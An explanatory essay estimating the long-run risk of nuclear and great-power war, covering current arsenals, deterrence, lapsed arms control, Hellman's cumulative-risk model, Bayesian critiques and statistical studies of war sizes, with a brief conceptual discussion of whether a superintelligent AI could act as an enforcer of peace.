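# Nuclear and great-power war over the coming centuries, with and without a superintelligent guarantor of peace

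## Nuclear deterrence, great-power war and the kinds of AI in question

A great power is a state able to fight a major war against any other state. Today the main ones are the United States, China and Russia. All three have nuclear weapons, so a war between any two could turn into a nuclear war. States have kept nuclear weapons for some eighty years and show little sign of giving them up. Even if a nuclear war is unlikely in any given year, the risk may build up to an intolerable level over three centuries.

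The yearly risk of an event, such as a nuclear war, is the probability that it begins within one year, and the cumulative risk is the probability that it happens at least once over a longer period. The size of a nuclear war also matters, because the term covers everything from a single warhead over a fleet at sea to an exchange of thousands. A nuclear catastrophe is an event in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. Whether a nuclear catastrophe could also be an existential one is disputed.

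For most of the nuclear age, people tried to prevent war through threats, treaties, inspections and hotlines between capitals. Artificial intelligence might help them do this better. More speculatively, a superintelligent system might become powerful enough to keep the peace itself. A world that decided never to build such a system would give up that protection, if it was ever available, and would avoid whatever dangers came with it.

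### Who has the weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Together they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes this count in its yearbook every year.

| State | Deployed | Stored | Retired | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
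| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | – | 60 |
| All | 4,012 | 5,733 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

Deployed warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Stored warheads would need some preparation before use, and retired ones are waiting to be dismantled. The total still falls each year only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The usable stockpile (deployed plus stored) rose by about 130 over 2025. About 90 of those are Russian, and Kristensen and Korda attribute most of the Russian rise to a revision of their own estimate, so the increase is weaker evidence of a build-up than it first appears.

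SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes China's arsenal as the fastest-growing of the nine nuclear-armed states. China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than either Russia or the United States, but far fewer warheads to put on them. Even if it passed 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many as either country has in its usable stockpile today.

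All of these figures are estimates, and some are less certain than others. The estimate of 34 deployed Chinese warheads, for instance, is based partly on what American officials have told Kristensen and Korda in private.

### How deterrence works

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. It is official policy in China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, whose governments jointly affirmed in the White House's *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022) that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should "deter aggression, and prevent war".

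The threat works only if a would-be attacker believes that enough of the victim's weapons would survive the first strike, and that the victim would then use them. A state whose forces would survive in sufficient numbers has a second-strike capability. Submarines supply most of this capability for the United States, because an enemy cannot find them at sea. Kristensen and Korda place about 970 American warheads on submarines and 400 on missiles in silos, whose locations are known. If a surprise attack destroyed every silo and every submarine in port, and half the submarine warheads were in port that day, nearly 500 warheads would remain. The most common American submarine warhead has a yield of 90 kilotons, about six times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It is hard to think of anything an attacker could gain that would be worth retaliation on that scale.

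Counterforce is the attempt to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. A state can attempt this without using nuclear weapons itself. Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers in 2025, and Kristensen and Korda now count about 60 of these aircraft, down from about 67. Missile defence can support counterforce, since a state that destroyed most of an enemy's missiles on the ground might hope to shoot down the rest. The Trump administration plans a large missile defence system, Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion, according to SIPRI.

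Any of this can be dangerous even if a state is not planning a first strike, because a rival that fears its own silos would not survive one has a reason to fire early.

Firing early requires early warning. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, and ground radars can confirm its track once it rises above their horizon. Russia and the United States both want two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before anyone authorises retaliation. China appears to be building a similar system. According to Kristensen and Korda, the US Defense Department believes Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

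An ICBM takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that or less. Part of that time goes to detecting the launch and confirming it by radar, and officers then have to assess the data and get the leader on the line. Crews also need time to receive an order and launch their own missiles from their silos before the incoming ones land. The leader may therefore have less than ten minutes to decide, and may have almost no time if the missile comes from a submarine.

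Launch on warning means firing within that window, before the incoming warheads land. A leader with submarines safely at sea does not strictly need it, because he can absorb the attack and retaliate with what is left. Yet Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. For decades China stored its warheads apart from its missiles. It now seems to be moving towards launch on warning, while its government still promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Those two policies are compatible as long as the warning is correct, but a launch after a false alarm would be a first strike. A near miss is an incident in which accident, error or escalation might have led to nuclear use but did not.

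### Where arms control stands

Arms agreements are meant to ease these tensions by capping weapons and letting each side check that the other complies, which is called verification. New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit the American and Russian strategic arsenals. It capped each country at 700 deployed missiles and bombers and required them to declare their forces to each other.

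New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, as both SIPRI and the Arms Control Association report. According to the Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Putin had offered to keep respecting the treaty's central limits while the two sides worked out a new framework, and Trump turned him down. The Association is an American advocacy group with a low opinion of Trump's diplomacy.

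Both countries could now deploy more warheads without building new ones. Each American silo missile carries one warhead, but half of these missiles can take up to three, and the spare warheads are in storage. SIPRI expects deployments on both sides to rise in the coming years. Outsiders also lost their best source of official numbers when the treaty ended, which is one reason Kristensen and Korda stress that their own numbers are uncertain.

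Washington and Moscow still follow a range of smaller risk-reduction measures from the cold war, as the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* points out. They notify each other before certain missile launches, and each runs a round-the-clock risk reduction centre. China has far fewer such arrangements with Russia and barely any with the United States. American and Chinese officials last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023. Beijing then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Washington had already broken off strategic talks with Moscow because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

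Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first three-way summit their countries had held. The full text of their agreement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points, covering United Nations reform, petroleum products, international courts and, last, nuclear weapons. The three presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no limit on any weapon, no timetable for talks and no monitoring. Putin conceded afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anybody to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

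Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed the line about nuclear war in 1985, and five nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine weeks later.

Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among China, Russia and the United States. It also reports China's long-standing demand that the other two countries substantially reduce their larger arsenals before China accepts limits. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi left this demand out of the statement he released before the meeting, but one omission is weak evidence of a change in policy. After the summit, the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said that diplomats would continue the work but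 that no three-way consultations were scheduled, according to *Ушаков*, from the Russian outlet Life.ru.

### What kind of AI, and in what role

The treaties have stalled because of a commitment problem, in which states cannot bind themselves to a promise that they will later gain by breaking. A signatory can cheat, withdraw or wait for the treaty to expire, and no higher authority can stop a great power from doing so. The United Nations Security Council can authorise force against most countries, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto its use against themselves.

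A guarantor is a body with the power to detect and stop any breach of the peace by any state. It could be an AI or a world government with a monopoly of force, though no great power has shown any interest in submitting to such a government.

The argument involves two kinds of AI. Narrow AI, or tool AI, means systems that do tasks people set them and pursue no goals of their own. A program that counts missile silos in satellite photographs is narrow AI, even if it counts better than every human analyst. Militaries already use AI around their nuclear forces, and analysts assume they use it mostly for jobs such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. Superintelligence, which nobody has built, means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy.

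An AI system's intelligence and its power are separate matters, and conflating them causes much confusion. If Washington accused Moscow of hiding 200 warheads above an agreed limit, what an AI might do about it would depend on both.

An AI adviser would tell one government or both what the evidence supports, what the other side probably wants and which compromise might hold. A narrow system could do this in a limited way. A superintelligence could also do it, but in either case the leaders would be free to ignore the advice.

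As an arbitrator, the AI would hear the dispute with both governments' consent and issue a ruling, for example that the 200 warheads exist and must go. Russia could ignore the ruling, but it might still do some good, because a respected finding is harder to dismiss than a rival's accusation. Great powers have a poor record with international courts, however. The International Criminal Court, which issued an arrest warrant for Putin in 2023, is a criminal court rather than an arbitrator between states, but the response to it suggests how great powers might treat an arbitrator. The Trump administration has imposed sweeping sanctions on the court (Lotz 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). In Shenzhen, Trump, Putin and Xi declared state consent to be of paramount importance and warned that such bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction".

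States cannot ignore an enforcer's rulings. If it ruled that the 200 warheads must go, it could disable the missiles, seize the warheads or halt the army that tried to protect them. Only an AI in this role would be a guarantor. People who propose a guarantor generally have a superintelligence in mind, since it is hard to see how anything less could overpower a nuclear-armed great power that resisted. Such a system would be very odd by the standards of deterrence, because the ability to stop any state from launching is in effect a perfect counterforce capability against everyone, and no state would keep a second strike against it.

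There are roughly four views of the long-run danger. Some people hold that any persistent yearly risk, however small, makes nuclear war nearly certain over enough centuries. Others think that deterrence has made war between great powers so obviously ruinous that the risk is low and will stay low. Many in arms control regard the danger as serious but believe that treaties, inspection and narrow AI could reduce it to a tolerable level. And some conclude that only a superintelligent guarantor could end great-power war for good, because states could break any weaker arrangement.

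## The case that a small yearly risk becomes near certainty

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped invent public-key cryptography, has argued since the 1980s that a world relying on nuclear deterrence will sooner or later have a nuclear war. C. P. Snow, a British novelist and physicist, had already predicted in 1960 that one would come within a decade. In the 1980s the campaigner Helen Caldicott warned that the arms build-up would make nuclear war a mathematical certainty, as Nye recalls in *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?* (2022). Hellman added an explicit model and later estimated its inputs.

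In *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985), Hellman divided history into two states, armed peace and global war. Before nuclear weapons, the world could move in both directions. It entered global war in 1914 and 1939, and returned to armed peace in 1918 and 1945. Hellman assumed that a nuclear world war would end civilisation, which would make it what mathematicians call an absorbing state, one the world could enter but never leave. If every year carries at least some fixed chance of entering that state, the world eventually will.

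Hellman compared the risk to Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, the player has a 1 in 6 chance of dying on the first pull, 66.5% within six pulls and 97.4% within twenty. With six hundred chambers, death takes about a hundred times as long but is just as certain eventually. In Hellman's view, every small war, every nuclear threat and every day on which a missile or computer could fail is another pull of the trigger. For the same reason, he thought disarmament was insufficient. He argued in *Nuclear War* that halving the 50,000 warheads of the time would not change the outcome, and that scrapping them all would not either, because people would still know how to build new ones and would be under great pressure to do so during a war.

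The chance of at least one nuclear war grows in the same way whether or not the world recovers from the first, so the argument does not depend on whether such a war would end civilisation.

### From a yearly risk to a cumulative one

Let p be the yearly risk of nuclear war. The chance of getting through one year without a war is 1 − p. To get through two years, the world must get through the first and then the second, and if the risk is the same in both, the chance of that is (1 − p) × (1 − p). For T years it is (1 − p)^T. Either the world gets through all T years or it has at least one war, so the cumulative risk is

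P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

Over short periods, the total risk is roughly the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years, so a yearly risk of 0.1% comes to about 1% over ten years. Over longer periods, multiplying overstates the risk. A yearly risk of 1% comes to 63% over a century, but multiplying would give 100%.

The table applies the formula to three yearly risks, all within the range of the estimates Hellman has made over the years.

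| Yearly risk | Over 100 years | Over 500 years | Over 1,000 years | War becomes more likely than not after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 5% | 22% | 39% | about 1,390 years |
| 0.25% | 22% | 71% | 92% | about 280 years |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | almost 100% | about 70 years |

Every row eventually reaches near certainty, but the timing differs enormously. At 1% a year, a child born today will more likely than not live to see a nuclear war. At 0.05%, the chance of avoiding one stays above half for nearly fourteen centuries, longer than almost any political institution has lasted. In *Rethinking National Security*, Hellman notes that a risk between these, 1 in 500 a year, would come to nearly 1 in 6 over an 80-year life, about the same as each generation playing Russian roulette once.

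The argument therefore depends heavily on p, the yearly probability of nuclear war, which nobody has measured. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, shares Hellman's alarm but concedes that p is unknown and that estimates vary widely. He is sure only that it is above zero, because so many close calls have occurred.

### How Hellman estimates the yearly risk

Engineers estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened by breaking it into a chain of smaller failures, some of which have happened, and multiplying the probabilities along the chain. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, illustrates the method with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. In that crash, debris burst a tyre, the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, and the resulting fire brought the plane down. Concorde's tyres had been failing at least ten times as often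 as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a tank. The first two failures in the chain had therefore happened repeatedly before the first fatal crash.

Hellman applied this method to nuclear war in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*, published in an engineering society's magazine in 2008. He considered a single chain of events, a crisis over Cuba like that of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet missiles on the island. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a Stanford University handout for his students, sets out the steps.

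| Step | Estimate | Basis | Yearly risk so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Something happens that could start a Cuban crisis | 6% a year | Three such events in 50 years | 6% |
| It turns into a major crisis | 1 in 3 | One of the three did | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | Judgement, drawing on participants in 1962 | 0.2% to 1% |
| The fighting grows into full-scale nuclear war | 10% to 50% | Judgement | 0.02% to 0.5% |

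The three events were the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, Ronald Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defence in eastern Europe. Only the first led to a major crisis.

Hellman had little evidence for the third step except the recollections of the Americans involved. President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because the Americans had not known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet forces on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. He used the same range for the last step. Kennedy and his defence secretary may well have meant full-scale war, which would make the last step unnecessary and the risk higher, but Hellman kept the step to avoid looking alarmist.

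The result, 0.02% to 0.5% a year, amounts to a risk of about 1.5% to 32% over a 78-year life. Hellman compares it with the failure rate of a modern nuclear power plant, which is below 0.0001% a year. That is a good argument for taking the danger seriously, but it is much weaker support for the claim of near certainty, because over 500 years the same range gives a risk of about 10% to 92%.

Hellman calls his range a lower bound because it leaves out every cause of war except a crisis over Cuba. Accidents and lesser crises must add something to the total, but his claim still seems too strong. The three starting events cancel out of the calculation (three in fifty, times one in three, is one in fifty), so the 2% rests on a single crisis. By the usual 95% standard, one crisis in fifty years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 9 years to about one every 2,000 years. Hellman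 also picked Cuba because a crisis had happened there. When he later counted crises that serious anywhere in the world, he still found only one in 66 years, which gives 1.5% a year instead of 2%.

Hellman has since replaced the chain with a rougher method. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, his evidence to a study of nuclear risk ordered by Congress, Hellman (2020) tried to rule out yearly risks that were plainly too high or too low. At 10% a year, the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of avoiding nuclear war for sixty years. At 0.1%, current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a nuclear war occurred. But a thousand years would also bring some fifteen crises like that of 1962, and in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) put the chance of full-scale war in each above 10%. That left 1% a year,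 by which he meant anything from 0.3% to 3%.

The upper limit is sound, but the lower one has weaker support. One crisis in 66 years, with a 10% chance of war each time, gives a yearly risk of 0.15%, barely above the figure he wanted to exclude. To reach 1% from such crises alone, two in every three would have to end in full-scale war, which is higher than even Kennedy's estimate. Hellman could answer that most of the danger may come from other events, since he claims only that the worst month of 1962 probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. That is possible, but then most of his 1% would come from events he has not put into the calculation.

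### How little the peace since 1945 proves

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki. Many people find this reassuring, and it is some evidence that the risk is low. We can use the formula to calculate how strong that evidence is.

If the yearly risk of nuclear war is p, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − p)^81. By the usual convention, a value of p is ruled out at 95% confidence if it makes that chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)^81 equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3.6%, so the record rules out only yearly risks above that. At a yearly risk of 3.6%, a war would become more likely than not within two decades. Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, and counting from then raises the limit to 4.1%.

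The record barely helps to distinguish between yearly risks below the limit. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 96% if the yearly risk is 0.05%, and 44% if it is 1%. That favours the lower figure by roughly two to one, which is too little to change a strong opinion either way. Excluding a yearly risk of 1% would take about 300 years without nuclear war.

Hellman suggests looking at how close the peaceful years came to war. He imagines each year as a coin toss in which heads means war. Sixty-six tails in a row prove little on their own, but they are more reassuring if the coin landed flat every time than if it sometimes teetered on its edge first.

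Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, develops this idea with Bayesian statistics, which starts with a set of probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. For the Cuban missile crisis, he gave Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates equal weight and got a 21.3% chance of war. He lowered this to 11.5% because neither a major military provocation nor a war had followed, and then to 7.5% to account for the other crises of the cold war, which he treated as together equal in danger to one more Cuba. Two such crises gave a combined risk of 14.3%. A similar calculation for accidents and false alarms gave 34.9%. The combined risk from crises and accidents over the 44 years of the cold war was 44.3%, or 1.3% a year.

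Accounting for survival thus cut the estimate for a Cuban-scale crisis by nearly two thirds, but the estimated chance of nuclear war during the cold war was still only slightly below 50%. These estimates are uncertain, because Lundgren chose many of the inputs himself and the result is very sensitive to one of them. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, though he had no firm evidence that it was. Lundgren counts this as the one mishap that a military system misidentified as an enemy attack. Without that classification, his estimate of the risk from accidents drops from 34.9% to 14.6%, and the combined yearly figure from 1.3% to about 0.7%.

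The record may also be biased by an observer selection effect. A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so anyone looking back will find that no such war took place, however likely it was. The years since 1945 therefore provide no evidence about the risk of such a war.

The effect matters little for other wars. Ten million deaths, the threshold for a nuclear catastrophe, would be about 0.1% of the world's population. Nearly everyone would have survived to observe such a war, so its absence is ordinary evidence about the risk. If one nuclear war in ten would kill everyone, the record would limit only the risk of the wars that leave survivors, and the upper limit on the risk of any nuclear war would rise from 3.6% a year to about 4%. The bias becomes serious only if nearly every nuclear war would cause extinction. A war that killed half of humanity is an intermediate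 case, because it would leave fewer people to look back on it, though still billions.

### When the yearly risk is unknown or changing

All the calculations in the table treat p as a known number. It isn't one, and this makes a surprising difference over long periods.

Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is equally likely to be 0.05% or 1%. The chance of 500 years without nuclear war is 78% if the risk is 0.05%, and under 1% if it is 1%. The overall chance is the average of the two, 39%, so the cumulative risk is 61%. Averaging the yearly risks first, to get 0.525%, would wrongly give a cumulative risk of 93%.

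This happens because whichever of the two rates is the true one applies every year. Over enough time, nearly all the remaining chance of peace comes from the case where the true rate is the lower one. The 81 years already past strengthen the effect slightly, making the lower rate about twice as likely as the higher one and raising the chance of another 500 years without nuclear war to a little over half.

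A more even-handed starting assumption gives a similar result. When Lundgren knows nothing about a probability, he starts with the Jeffreys prior, a standard assumption that spreads belief over every value from 0% to 100%, with somewhat more weight near the two ends. If the only evidence is 81 years without a nuclear war, this gives an average yearly risk of 0.6%. If the risk were known to be exactly 0.6%, the chance of another 500 years without a nuclear war would be about 5%. Including the uncertainty about the risk raises that chance to 37%. Someone impressed by the near misses would put less weight on very low risks and get a lower chance. Still, much of the apparent certainty of war comes from treating a guess about the yearly risk as exact.

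Another objection, from the American political scientist Joseph Nye, is that the coin-toss picture assumes each year is independent of the last, whereas human affairs are more like loaded dice. A crisis may frighten leaders into caution, or may leave them angrier and better armed. The Wilson Quarterly (1985) had published a related complaint about "Murphy's Law thinking", which makes disaster look inevitable because of the nature of international politics.

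The calculation can accommodate Nye's objection because it doesn't require the years to be independent. Let p₁ be the risk in the first year, p₂ the risk in the second if the first was peaceful, and so on. The chance of peace for T years is then (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_T). Nye's objection does undermine the idea that the yearly risk stays constant. Hellman claimed in 1985 that war is inevitable even if the probability varies with time, so long as it never reaches zero. As stated, this is false. If the yearly risk began at 1% and halved every year, it would never reach zero, yet the chance of war ever occurring would be only about 2%. Inevitability requires the yearly risks to add up without limit, as they do if the risk never drops below some fixed level above zero. Hellman later defended a constant rate more modestly, arguing that nobody can tell in advance which years will be the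 dangerous ones, so an average is the best available guide. That is reasonable for the next few decades but a much bolder assumption for the next five centuries, and people who trust deterrence think the rate is already falling.

For nuclear war to be 95% likely within 500 years, the yearly risk would have to average about 0.6%. For it to be that likely within 300 years, the risk would have to average 1%. Hellman's best guess of 1% is high enough for both, but the top of his 2008 range, 0.5%, is too low for either. Someone who gives serious weight to the possibility that the yearly risk will stay at 0.05% cannot consistently call war within 500 years nearly certain, though they may well think it more likely than not.

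The case also depends on the world being unlikely to reach a lasting peace first. Hellman says that war is inevitable on the current path, and his 1985 model included a third state besides armed peace and global war, a "world beyond war" that would also be permanent once reached. If the yearly chance of war, p, and the yearly chance of reaching lasting peace, q, stay constant, the chance that war comes first is p / (p + q). With a yearly risk of war of 0.25%, that is 100% if lasting peace is impossible, 50% if q is also 0.25%, and 20% if q is 1%.

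Hellman expected lasting peace to come from a change in how people think about war. A superintelligent guarantor would be another route. The loss to a world that ruled it out would depend on how much the guarantor would add to q, and on whether treaties or deterrence could lower p enough without it.

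## The case that deterrence holds and great-power war is fading

Hellman's argument that nuclear war is inevitable fails if the yearly risk falls fast enough. People who trust deterrence expect it to keep falling. They argue that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious and that war itself has lost much of its appeal, which are better reasons than the 81 years without a nuclear war. Superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, also put the risk well below Hellman's 1% a year.

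### Why nuclear states might be cautious

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, made the best-known defence of deterrence. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he thought it odd that "a happy nuclear past leads many to expect an unhappy nuclear future".

His argument starts from the fact that no authority above states protects them. Each state must protect itself, and it is less careful about going to war when it expects to lose little. In 1853 and 1854, Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia and blundered into the Crimean War with vague plans and little information. In 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev knew they might lose everything and acted with extreme caution.

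Nuclear weapons also make winning a war dangerous, because a nuclear-armed state that is losing can use one, and then a larger one. This risk grows as its enemy gets closer to victory. An attacker can therefore safely seek only small gains, which are seldom worth a war.

Some of the old motives for war disappear as well. States used to want extra territory to defend themselves in depth, but a state that can destroy its attacker from a submarine has little need of it. States also used to misjudge each other's strength, which could shift when a new weapon made older ones obsolete, as the British battleship Dreadnought did in 1906. Missiles do not have to fight each other, so a better Russian missile does not make American missiles obsolete.

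Waltz argued that deterrence holds only if both rivals have a second-strike capability and neither makes a breakthrough in missile defence. The Trump administration hopes to achieve such a breakthrough with Golden Dome.

Another condition for peace no longer holds. Waltz attributed the peace partly to nuclear weapons and partly to there being only two great powers. Each knew exactly who threatened it, and neither depended much on allies who might defect. He did not expect a third state to join them for a long time, but China now has, and by his own reasoning a world with three great powers is more prone to miscalculation. He remained confident about the weapons themselves, which he called "a tremendous force for peace" in *Nuclear myths and political realities* (Waltz, 1990).

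Nuclear states sometimes fight each other. In May 2025, India and Pakistan attacked targets deep inside each other's territory in their most serious conflict of this century. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats this as one of several cases in which an opponent called a nuclear power's bluff. The conflict fits Waltz's theory better than this reading suggests, since it stopped well short of the kind of victory that might have provoked nuclear retaliation. But every such conflict has some chance of escalating into a large war.

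### Why war may have lost its appeal

Fear of retaliation is a poor explanation for why nuclear states have not used their weapons against countries that have none. The Eisenhower administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War, when neither North Korea nor China had any. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that a taboo has developed since then, a widespread revulsion against nuclear weapons of every size. She writes that it has made options some American officials once found plausible, such as using small nuclear weapons on a battlefield, "practically unthinkable".

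A strong taboo would lower the risk early, because a leader who never considers using a battlefield nuclear weapon will not start the escalation that might follow. But the taboo may be fragile, since a single successful use of a nuclear weapon could destroy it. Tannenwald's more recent *The Great Unraveling* describes the decline of the norms that restrained nuclear states after the cold war. *Russia’s invasion of Ukraine has eroded the nuclear taboo*, from CISAC, a security studies centre at Stanford, blames the war for some of the damage. Still, Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, even when its invasion was going badly.

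John Mueller, another American political scientist, wrote in 1990 that developed countries still have conflicts of interest but have increasingly abandoned the idea of settling them by war (quoted in Spagat, 2023, *The Decline of Conventional War*). If he is right, the peace does not depend on nuclear weapons and might outlast them. The great powers of western Europe were fighting each other less often well before 1945, which supports his view.

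The psychologist Steven Pinker placed this in a much longer history in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that many kinds of violence have declined. He calls the period since the Second World War the Long Peace, a term he took from the historian John Lewis Gaddis. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, recounts Gaddis's astonishment that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war through crises that would probably have led to one in earlier times. Pinker considers a war that kills 100 million people extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely".

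Governments have also repaired some of the weaknesses that past crises and accidents exposed. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and eight months later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. In 1968 an American bomber crashed in Greenland with four hydrogen bombs on board, and the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. In 1979 a training scenario appeared on live American warning screens as a Soviet attack, and the military then built a separate site for such tests. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais takes the false alarms as evidence that the safeguards worked. Repairs like these lower the long-run risk only if people remove faults faster than new technology introduces them.

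### What a falling risk does to the total

Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.25% today and falls steadily, halving every 50 years. The yearly risks over the first 50 years add up to about 9%. Each later 50-year period adds half as much as the one before, so the sum never passes about 18%. The chance that a nuclear war ever happens is then about 1 − e^(−0.18), or just under 17%.

The risk might fall more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years since 1945. Starting from 0.25% now, it would halve by 2107, when the nuclear age will be twice as old as it is today, and halve again by 2269. The chance of peace from now until year T of the nuclear age would be about (81/T)^0.2, where 0.2 is today's yearly risk multiplied by 81. This shrinks towards zero as T grows, so war would still be certain eventually, but it would take about 2,400 years to become more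 likely than not and more than 200 million years to become 95% likely.

| How the yearly risk falls from 0.25% | Over 100 years | Over 500 years | Over 1,000 years | Ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It halves every 50 years | 13% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| It falls in proportion to 1/t | 15% | 33% | 41% | 100% |
| It halves every 50 years until it reaches 0.05%, then stays there | 13% | 29% | 44% | 100% |

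A constant annual risk of 0.25% would give 22%, 71% and 92% over the same periods. The three kinds of decline give similar results over the first century. After that, the cumulative risk depends mostly on whether the decline continues. If the annual risk levels off, even at 0.05%, war again becomes inevitable eventually.

These figures also limit how much risk of nuclear war a guarantor of peace could remove. If the risk halves every 50 years, a perfect guarantor that took over today would remove a 17% chance of nuclear war. One that took over after another century of peace would remove a chance of only about 4%.

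A falling estimate of the risk is weak evidence that the risk itself is falling. Someone who starts from the Jeffreys prior and assumes a constant risk will lower their estimate in roughly the 1/t pattern as peaceful years go by, even if the true risk is not falling.

For the risk to keep halving, some process must go on making the world safer for centuries. Waltz's incentives explain why the risk might be low, but they would not obviously keep reducing it, since they were about as strong in 1962 as they are now. A gradual change in attitudes, as Mueller and Pinker suggest, could keep reducing it, and so could the gradual repair of safeguards. If attitudes have been changing in this way, wars should have become rarer or smaller.

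### How chance could produce a long peace

The sizes of wars have a heavy tail, which means that a few wars are far larger than all the others combined. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this with the heights of Americans. If heights followed this kind of pattern, with the same average as now, 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone who met them in random order would pass long runs of tiny people and might conclude that giants had died out, just as a long run of smaller wars might lead people to conclude that enormous ones had ended.

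Clauset, an American computer scientist, tested whether the decades since 1940 could be a run of that kind. He used a list of 95 interstate wars that began from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars are consistent with a constant chance of a new war. For wars with more than about 7,000 deaths, the sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−1.53). About 30% of the wars that pass 7,000 deaths also pass 70,000, about 9% pass 700,000 and between 2% and 3% pass 7 million. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, had found much the same pattern in the 1940s with far less data.

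Clauset studied 95 wars and defined the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Nineteen large wars began from 1823 to 1939, one every 6.2 years on average, but only five began from 1940 to 2003, one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could explain the difference, he simulated many histories that kept each war's date but drew its size at random from the whole list, which removes any real trend in size. Of these histories, 62% had a stretch of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars, and 11% had a burst like that of 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began.

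The 62% figure weakens the optimists' case less than it seems to, because it counts quiet stretches anywhere in the record, while their claim is about the one that began at about the same time as the nuclear age. If large wars had come at a constant rate since 1823, there would be about a 10% chance that five or fewer of the 24 fell after 1939. That is not strong evidence of a change, particularly since people choose the date partly because the worst war on record came just before it.

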